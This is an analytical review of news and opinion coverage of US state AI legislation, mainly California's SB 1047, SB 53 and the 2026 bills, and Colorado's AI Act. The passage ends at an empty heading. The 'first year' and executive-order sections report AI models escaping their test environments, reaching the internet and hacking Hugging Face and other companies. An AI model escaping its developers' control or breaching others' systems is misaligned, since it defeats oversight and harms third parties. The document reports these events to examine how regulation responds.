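# Tech Policy Press coverage of US state AI laws, from California's SB 1047 to the 2026 sessions

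## Tech Policy Press and the debate over California's SB 1047

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit outlet that publishes reporting, analysis and opinion on technology and democracy. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who chairs the board. The two provided much of its early funding, alongside small donations from individuals. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, incorporated in Texas under an earlier name, Protego Press. Foundation grants and reader donations now pay for most of its work. It lists the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, Reset.tech and the Omidyar Network among its 2025 funders, as well as the search company DuckDuckGo, which made a charitable donation. It does not offer sponsorships to businesses. Its editors say that they have full authority over what they publish and that opinions are the authors' own. They also disclose that some contributors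 work for organizations that share funders with the outlet.

Tech Policy Press sorts articles under labels such as News, Analysis, Perspective (opinion) and Podcast, but these do not cleanly separate staff from outside writers. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) ran as Analysis, though two of its three authors worked at a consulting firm. The 2024 articles on SB 1047 show no label, so readers have to rely on the note about each author's employer.

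A few terms recur throughout this coverage. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which these laws define mainly by the computing power used to train them. A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is a business or agency that uses an AI system on people, for example to screen job applicants. Preemption is when federal law overrides state law.

States write AI laws largely because Congress has not. In *What's Going On In California?*, a podcast recorded by Hendrix (2024), Khari Johnson, a reporter at the California news site CalMatters, cited the state's 2018 data privacy law as a precedent. When it passed, many people said they would rather Congress acted, but six years later Congress still had not. Johnson added that California has a full-time legislature whose committees keep experts on staff, which few other states can match. Most of the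 world's leading AI firms are also in California, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in an essay on SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day.

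That text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to very few companies. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million in computing costs at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would reset the two computing figures each year, while the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

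The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, an annual compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours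 of learning of a safety incident. It barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers.

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" was mostly narrow. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same casualty and damage thresholds applied when a model, acting with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final, open-ended clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

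Wiener had already softened the bill. The version that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described in July required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and required developers to file copies with a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August Wiener dropped the division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations but had no power to police companies. Tech Policy Press's *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024) attributed the changes to pressure from companies including Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet, and reported that Wiener had also given up the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. One of the two opinion pieces the outlet ran on August 23 centered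 on the loss of that power.

### The case that the bill had lost its teeth

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns mainly for disclosure of the data used to train AI. They had liked the February version of SB 1047, even though it didn't require that disclosure, because they said it created the AI industry's first duty of care and backed it with a dedicated regulator and an attorney general who could sue negligent companies. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) argued that by late August lobbying had removed the regulator and turned requirements into suggestions. Worst of all, in their view, the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an offshore driller to account only after an oil spill. They still hoped the bill, if passed, would be a foundation to build on, but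 they feared that legislators would treat a weak law as proof that they had dealt with AI and would decline to do more.

The claim about lawsuits does not match the bill's final text. The enforcement section would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It listed injunctions separately and did not make them conditional on harm. On a plain reading, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to write a missing protocol before anyone was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly reported liability for harm or imminent threats.

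The audit, the protocol, the signed statement and the incident reports were all still mandatory. Eleveld and Jaisimha had a stronger case about the direction in which the bill had changed, because a developer who broke the rules without causing harm or imminent danger faced no civil penalty under its main penalty clause. In their analogy, the state could have taken the driller to court over missed inspections but could have fined it only when a spill had happened or was about to. The fines were also modest for companies of this size. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so the developer of a model that cost exactly $100 million to train faced a fine of at most $10 million for a first violation. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages.

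Tech Policy Press published more than one version of this rule. A week after the opinion piece, Lau and colleagues described a power to sue if a company's technology caused significant harm. A week after that, Jesús Alvarado, a reporting fellow at the outlet, wrote in *A Look at California's Sweeping AI Safety Bill* (2024) that the attorney general could act either when developers failed to comply or when their systems caused harm, which is closer to the text. But he also gave the training-cost threshold as $10 million, which is the figure in the fine-tuning rule. The correct threshold is $100 million, and the lower figure makes the opponents' warnings about startups sound much more plausible than they were.

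### The case that the bill would end open models

Ben Brooks approached the bill from the opposite side. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and so had a commercial interest in open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Once the files of such a model are released, its developer can neither monitor how people use them nor recall them. Yet Brooks (2024), *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, argues that the bill made the developer answerable for misuse and modification by others, and required it to trace a system's actions back to the underlying model. He likened this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

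He then argued that the bill covered far more than catastrophic harms. A developer would have to guarantee that its model could not cause $500 million in economic losses, even after "sophisticated bad actors" had spent $10 million modifying it. He considered the legal standards vague, with their meaning left for a jury to settle at trial, and thought few if any developers would release a model openly under those conditions. The bill would also affect more developers over time, because training budgets were multiplying every year. He concluded that it could suppress open models without explicitly banning them.

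The word "guarantee" is the weakest part. The final bill required reasonable care, the negligence-law standard of what a sensible person would do in the same position. Even the July version had required only reasonable assurance. A court would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The tracing duty also required only reasonable care, and only "to the extent reasonably possible". Brooks half concedes the point later in the same article when he complains of hazy "reasonable" and "appropriate" standards, since a standard that vague can hardly also demand the impossible. A month later, a Brookings (2024) commentary charged opponents in general with misstating how much confidence in safety the bill required and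 the reach of its "kill switch".

Brooks wrote that earlier drafts of the bill had required a "full shutdown" capability, and pointed out that no company could recall Meta's Llama 3, which people had downloaded more than eight million times in a month. The final bill kept the requirement but applied it to training runs and the models and copies "controlled by a developer", so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers.

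The $10 million figure was half of the test for when responsibility passed to somebody else, which is not how Brooks used it. A person who fine-tuned a model with enough computing power and spent more than $10 million became the developer of a new covered model. Brooks was concerned with modifications below that threshold, where the original developer remained responsible for what others had altered. The drafting there is odd, because the clause on fine-tuned copies covers those that used less than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap modifications that hobbyists and small firms make every day, although the developer's protocol still had to explain how its tests dealt with modification after training. It is unclear whether a court would have read the clause so literally.

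The $500 million minimum applied only to particular kinds of event. Ordinary fraud over a messaging app, one of Brooks's comparisons, would not have counted merely because the losses added up. He had some basis for calling the harms cumulative, though, because the bill counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks" and the clause on comparable harms had no clear limits.

Even with these corrections, Brooks was right that reasonable care would have weighed more heavily on open release, though only for models above the $100 million line. How much more heavily would have depended on the courts. The duty to install safeguards and the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk both extended to "covered model derivatives", which in these provisions included copies outside the developer's control, even unmodified ones on someone else's server. A company that sells access to a model through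 its own servers can add a filter or cut off a customer when something goes wrong, but one that publishes the files has to account for later misuse by strangers before it releases them.

### The veto

The bill divided both AI companies and AI researchers. Anthropic judged after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did eight California members of Congress, who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a veto. On the podcast, Hendrix observed that some of the bill's opponents were also critics of the companies, including Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who thought the bill focused too much on catastrophe. Johnson agreed with her and noted that a bill against discrimination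 by AI systems had failed in the same session. He would not predict Newsom's decision, but recalled that the governor had warned in May against over-regulating AI.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of what people used them for. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law that missed them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that a California-only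 approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

The bill's text supports the point about small models. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the statute fixed the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model trained from scratch for less would have stayed outside the law. The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The duties applied to large models regardless of use, but they concerned only critical harms, and a business that used such a model to summarize its email had no duties under the bill. Newsom was in effect asking for a law that covered deployers as well as developers, closer to the one Colorado had passed that May.

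Newsom's reasons for the veto came from neither of the August 23 articles. His message doesn't mention open models or object that the attorney general's powers were too weak. The closest overlap is with Eleveld and Jaisimha, who had also worried about false comfort, although they feared that legislators would be the ones to feel it. Newsom did sign a bill from that session that they had backed, the training-data disclosure bill AB 2013, as Friedland (2024) reported in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

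Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called the veto a setback that left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and said that voluntary commitments from industry were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. He found the governor's criticisms contradictory because they faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that Newsom's office had not raised these objections while there was still time to amend it. Still, he promised to work with the governor's new AI safety working group, and the following year he introduced a narrower bill, SB 53.

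Tech Policy Press seems to have given the veto little attention. *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024), its next monthly digest, came out two days after the veto. The opening highlights were House votes on children's online safety, court cases involving TikTok and Google, new federal guidance and reports, and nine AI bills that had cleared a House committee. They did not include the veto, though SB 1047 had led the section on California's AI bills in the previous month's roundup.

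## California after the veto: SB 53 and the 2026 bills

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of researchers to gather evidence on which to base new rules. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended "targeted interventions" and took no position on any bill. The three later described the report's principles as transparency and "trust but verify" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In practice, companies disclose how they manage severe risks, and the state gets some means of checking those disclosures.

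### The missing question of liability

On June 23, days after the report came out, Tech Policy Press ran a critical opinion piece by Jonathan Mehta Stein, a civil rights attorney who founded the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and David Evan Harris of UC Berkeley, who advises it. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argued that the report covered many aspects of AI policy but had nothing substantial on liability, meaning the ability of injured people to make AI companies pay. More than half of the legislative year was over, so they expected any liability bill to stall until at least 2026. They also feared that legislators would take the governor's endorsement of the report as a sign that he would veto the next liability bill too. The remaining alternatives were a ballot measure or the courts, and they thought the courts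 might take a decade.

They compared the working group to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. That comparison is unfair, because the group's report led to a signed law about three months later, but they were right in their forecast about liability.

They wrongly described SB 1047, though, as letting harmed parties seek accountability, but only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The bill left lawsuits to the attorney general, who could have sought penalties over much smaller harms. So Newsom had vetoed a duty of care enforced by state lawsuits, a weaker measure than the right to sue they had in mind.

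Wiener's later bill, SB 53, did not address them. It penalizes companies that fail to publish or report what it requires, but it sets no duty of reasonable care toward the public and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It also gives people injured by a model no new claim against its developer. At best, a lawyer could compare a company's published safety promises with what it did. The harms that Mehta Stein and Harris listed, such as scams, sexual deepfakes and discriminatory software, are mostly far too small in scale for SB 53 to cover, as they would have been for SB 1047. Both men supported SB 53 anyway and said they wished the year's bills went further.

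### How SB 53 works

In June, as Mehta Stein and Harris described it, SB 53 revived two elements of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. Wiener then amended it to follow the working group's report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025), an explainer published the next day by Cristiano Lima-Strong, now a senior editor at Tech Policy Press, covered the main duties accurately but left out the deadlines and the size of the fines. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, includes both in its point-by-point analysis, *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin.

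SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. SB 1047 had the same threshold but also required a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 drops the cost test and instead places extra duties on "large frontier developers", which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with little revenue would have only the basic duties, even if it trained an enormous model. Like the bill Newsom vetoed, SB 53 covers models based on their size, regardless of how people use them.

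The law addresses catastrophic risk, with a threshold of about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, twice SB 1047's dollar figure. It covers expert-level help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement; and a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

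SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, who is responsible for this, how the company protects its models from theft or tampering, and which national and international standards it follows. It must also cover risks from models used only internally. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details. They must follow the framework they publish, but they decide what goes into it. SB 53 drops SB 1047's pre-training duties and shutdown requirement.

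SB 53 requires developers to issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or an updated version of an existing one. The report lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes the assessments of catastrophic risk, and describes the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send regular summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not require the repeatable test records or yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

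The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines are longer than SB 1047's 72-hour limit for most incidents but shorter in emergencies, though the Future of Privacy Forum describes the change as a relaxation.

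Under SB 53, companies may not punish or silence employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They must tell staff about these rights and keep an anonymous reporting channel. SB 1047 also banned retaliation, so this is one of the parts of that bill that SB 53 preserved most fully.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue and far below SB 1047's caps. But a company can be penalized for a missing document even when no harm follows, which fixes the enforcement gap that Eleveld and Jaisimha complained about.

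SB 53 also retains CalCompute, SB 1047's plan for a public cloud computing cluster for AI research, and creates a consortium to design it. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general make those changes directly.

### Reactions and late changes

Lima-Strong found broader support for SB 53 than for SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had opened a path toward harmonization with the federal government, although neither had openly championed the bill. But two trade groups that count some of these companies as members, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, had urged a veto.

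Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) acknowledged that the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. He thought this could squeeze startups out and entrench the biggest firms. That concern is hard to reconcile with the law's heaviest duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue. He also welcomed talks in Congress about a federal standard.

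Lima-Strong quoted a supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI, who called the law a win for California and for the industry. Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*. The explainer would have been better if it had included this.

The most critical assessment came from the San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit newsroom. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability had been traded away. In December, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, added that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection. The final statute supports this claim. It protects mainly employees whose job is to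 assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. But "illusion" seems too strong, since the people the law covers are the ones most likely to know about such dangers.

Supporters of SB 53 answer the broader charge by arguing that disclosure is a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, while waiting leaves people exposed. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so on this view what they publish can inform stricter rules later. Cuéllar, one of the working group's leaders, co-wrote the report, so it is partly his account of the group's own idea. He has since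 moved to Anthropic.

I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the law capturing the evidence that matters.

 In the law's first summer it missed the most important case.

### The first year

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of this triggered SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), a Next Web article that draws on reporting by Politico.

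Most of SB 53's duties start when a company releases a model, and these models were still in testing. The law's list of incidents includes a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. It also includes a loss of control, but only if it injures someone or does major property damage.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin described OpenAI as a former opponent of the law and the first major lab to call for changes to it. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed two years earlier, included part of what it was now requesting, since the bill's safeguards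 would have applied from before training began.

Singer and colleagues reached a compatible view in November. They called SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They wrote that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces its successors. The events of 2026 gave legislators evidence for stricter rules, as expected under the theory behind SB 53, but the best evidence came from voluntary disclosure.

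### The fight over companion chatbots

Tech Policy Press gave more original reporting to two competing California bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. The legislature passed both bills in September 2025. In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) reported on the intense lobbying over them, supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

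AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots that did not meet certain safety criteria. Consumer advocates largely favored it. Several industry groups preferred SB 243, which mainly required companies to make it clearer to users that they were talking to an AI. In *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions*, an episode of the outlet's podcast, Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) put spending on the legislation at tens if not hundreds of thousands of dollars. The industry's main objection to AB 1064 was its breadth. In *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), CCIA warned that the bill would keep teenagers away from many chatbots, including models not designed as companions.

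Newsom agreed with the critics. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, writing that its broad restrictions could lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of AI, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. Bauer-Kahan blamed lobbying for the veto and told the paper that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. In 2025, Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento and Meta spent nearly $5 million. Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, but the totals cover all their lobbying, so it is unclear from them how much the companies spent on this bill or whether it changed Newsom's mind.

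### The bills of 2026

A year later the legislature sent Newsom another large batch of AI bills. Three lawyers at DLA Piper, a firm that advises companies on AI rules, carefully summarized the bills' requirements in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). But Tech Policy Press published the article on September 15, two weeks before the governor finished deciding on them.

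Newsom had already signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. It amends SB 243 to require companies that run companion chatbots to carry out and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" for child users and submit to independent child safety audits. The law also adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. Tobey and colleagues identified it as the only US law to require both the assessment and the audits. Newsom had earlier vetoed AB 1064 for going too far, but he accepted SB 1119, which leaves children access to companion chatbots.

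The most important employment bill was SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. For example, if a warehouse's software flagged a slow worker for dismissal, a manager would have to find support for the decision before acting on it. This requirement would fail its purpose if managers approved every recommendation, so it matters how much support they must find. The bill also bars employers from using these systems to predict which workers will exercise legal rights and then acting against them.

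Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 2025, but he signed this one on September 30, his last day to act. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported for CalMatters that unions had pressed him to sign nine AI bills and had tied their support for a presidential run to his decisions. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

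The review calls one of the workplace bills AB 1833, but its link leads to the correct bill, AB 1883. Governor Newsom's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, among the bills he signed. It stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect neural data, except for safety. Newsom also signed AB 1331, which restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, and SB 951, a labor-backed bill that the review's employment section leaves out. SB 951 appears to be the source of a new duty, listed in the announcement, to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. The announcement also describes new laws on bias in clinical decision tools and on digital impersonation, which match SB 503 and SB 1111 in the review.

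The two independent audit laws that Newsom signed in early September, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require frontier developers to undergo audits, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that AI companies must. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains both laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations, which developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues a developer, an audit by one of these organizations is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. AB 1405 creates a registry, starting in 2029, that AI auditors must join, and sets standards for their independence. A separate law, SB 1119, does require chatbot companies to undergo audits for child safety.

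### The executive order and its results

Newsom took up mandatory audits on September 18, in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies. It set deadlines in May and December 2027 for work on the audit laws, and gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on four possible changes:

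- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs;
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include recent losses of control.

The kill switch and the outside audits had both been in SB 1047. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), a story from CalMatters, reported that the governor was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed.

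The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, went further than the bill in places. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The headline proposals do not include a right for injured people to sue, so the gap that Mehta Stein and Harris identified in 2025 remains.

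None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A law that Becerra signs in 2027 would therefore normally start in 2028, unless it included an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

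## Colorado's AI Act, its delay and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems based on their use. Its main duties could apply to a cheap program that scores job applications but would not apply to a frontier model that writes advertising copy. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, was the main sponsor. The Senate passed it 33 to 1 and the House 54 to 9, according to *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), an entry in Tech Policy Press' legislation tracker. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. It was due to start on February 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed it and then replaced it before it took effect.

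### What the 2024 law required

The law's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

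The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The word "unlawful" suggests that the act banned little that had been legal before. Its main addition was a duty to look for discrimination in advance and take reasonable care to prevent it.

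Suppose a Denver retailer with several hundred employees buys a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. The tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which hurts women who took time off to raise children. Under the act, the vendor is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. The National Law Review noted that employers would "almost certainly" be deployers under the act, particularly in hiring.

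The 2024 law would have required the vendor to take reasonable care to protect applicants from any discrimination it knew about or could reasonably foresee. The vendor would have had to give the retailer documentation of the tool's known discrimination risks and of how it had managed its data, and to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it discovered that the tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

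The retailer had the same duty of care and more paperwork. It had to adopt a risk management policy, review the system every year and write an impact assessment, which should have revealed the problem with employment gaps. Before using the tool, it had to tell applicants that it would do so and why. A rejected applicant could then get an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal. The retailer also had 90 days to report any discrimination it discovered. If either company ignored these duties, the applicant could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

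### The August 2025 special session

Polis had signed the bill with reservations. In a letter, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the employment law blog Workforce Bulletin. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that soon afterwards he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed a joint letter promising changes. The legislature could not agree on any changes in its regular 2025 session, so Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that ran from August 21 to 26.

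Three days after the session ended, Tech Policy Press published the opinion piece *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025), which described two competing bills. Industry groups backed HB 1008, which would have delayed the law and, in Oduro's account, ultimately weakened it. Consumer advocates backed Rodriguez's AI Sunshine Act, SB 4, which would have kept protections against algorithmic discrimination but reduced the obligations of state agencies and businesses.

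The SB 4 talks ran into trouble over how far developers should be responsible for the effects of their systems. Responsibility is hard to assign even in the hiring example, because the retailer may have no way to see that the vendor chose to penalize employment gaps, and the vendor may never learn that the retailer set the cut-off at 60. A bill that eases the retailer's duties while keeping the protections has to rely more on the vendor, which is presumably why developers objected.

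Rodriguez told fellow senators that finding "a path forward that works for everyone" had become impossible, Oduro reported. Legislators removed everything from SB 4 except a new start date for the 2024 law, June 30, 2026.

### Oduro's argument

Serena Oduro, a policy manager who runs state policy work at the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, wrote as an advocate for laws like Colorado's. She argued that the delay gave the tech industry another legislative session to weaken the law or have it repealed. In her view, business groups warn about "stifling innovation" whatever a bill contains, and she listed SB 1047 among the earlier targets. She also pointed out that Polis had supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and suggested that he might be willing to give up Colorado's lead in regulating AI.

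The events she describes are well supported. Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025) also reported the delay and the abandoned attempt to strengthen the rules, and *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, confirms that Polis supported the moratorium. She infers that lobbying caused the delay, but she names no company or trade group, gives no spending figures and does not quote the disputed provisions. Rodriguez blames nobody in his statement. Her suggestion about Polis's motives is also a guess, though she words it cautiously.

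If the two camps had only blocked each other's bills, the original law would have started in February, which favored consumer advocates. Instead, they lost five months. This supports Oduro's reading of industry's power, although she doesn't make this argument herself.

On the same day, Tech Policy Press released the podcast episode *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025), in which Cristiano Lima-Strong interviewed Jesse Paul and Taylor Dolven, who had covered the fight for the Colorado Sun. The episode's summary describes "fierce lobbying by industry groups and consumer advocates" and predicts another round of contentious talks. It also wrongly implies that developers had to conduct the impact assessments. That duty fell on deployers, as the outlet's own tracker states.

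### The case against the 2024 law

Businesses said that the law went too far and would hurt innovation and eliminate jobs, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* reported their more specific complaint that the discrimination standard was too vague. This complaint has some merit, because the retailer in the example would have had to decide how much testing counted as reasonable care before any court had ruled on it, and the attorney general could have brought a case if the retailer guessed wrong.

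The evidence on jobs is weaker. The Gazette (2026) reported that a multibillion-dollar technology company that had decided to leave Colorado cited the law as a concern and compared it to the European Union's AI Act. This is one company's explanation, and the law had not yet taken effect.

Compliance costs are also hard to judge. The US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, has since complained that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what the replacement law's rules would cost businesses. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to produce one and to give companies at least a year to comply. Hospitals and school districts would have faced costs as well as tech companies, because any that used a covered system would have been deployers.

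### How SB 26-189 replaced it

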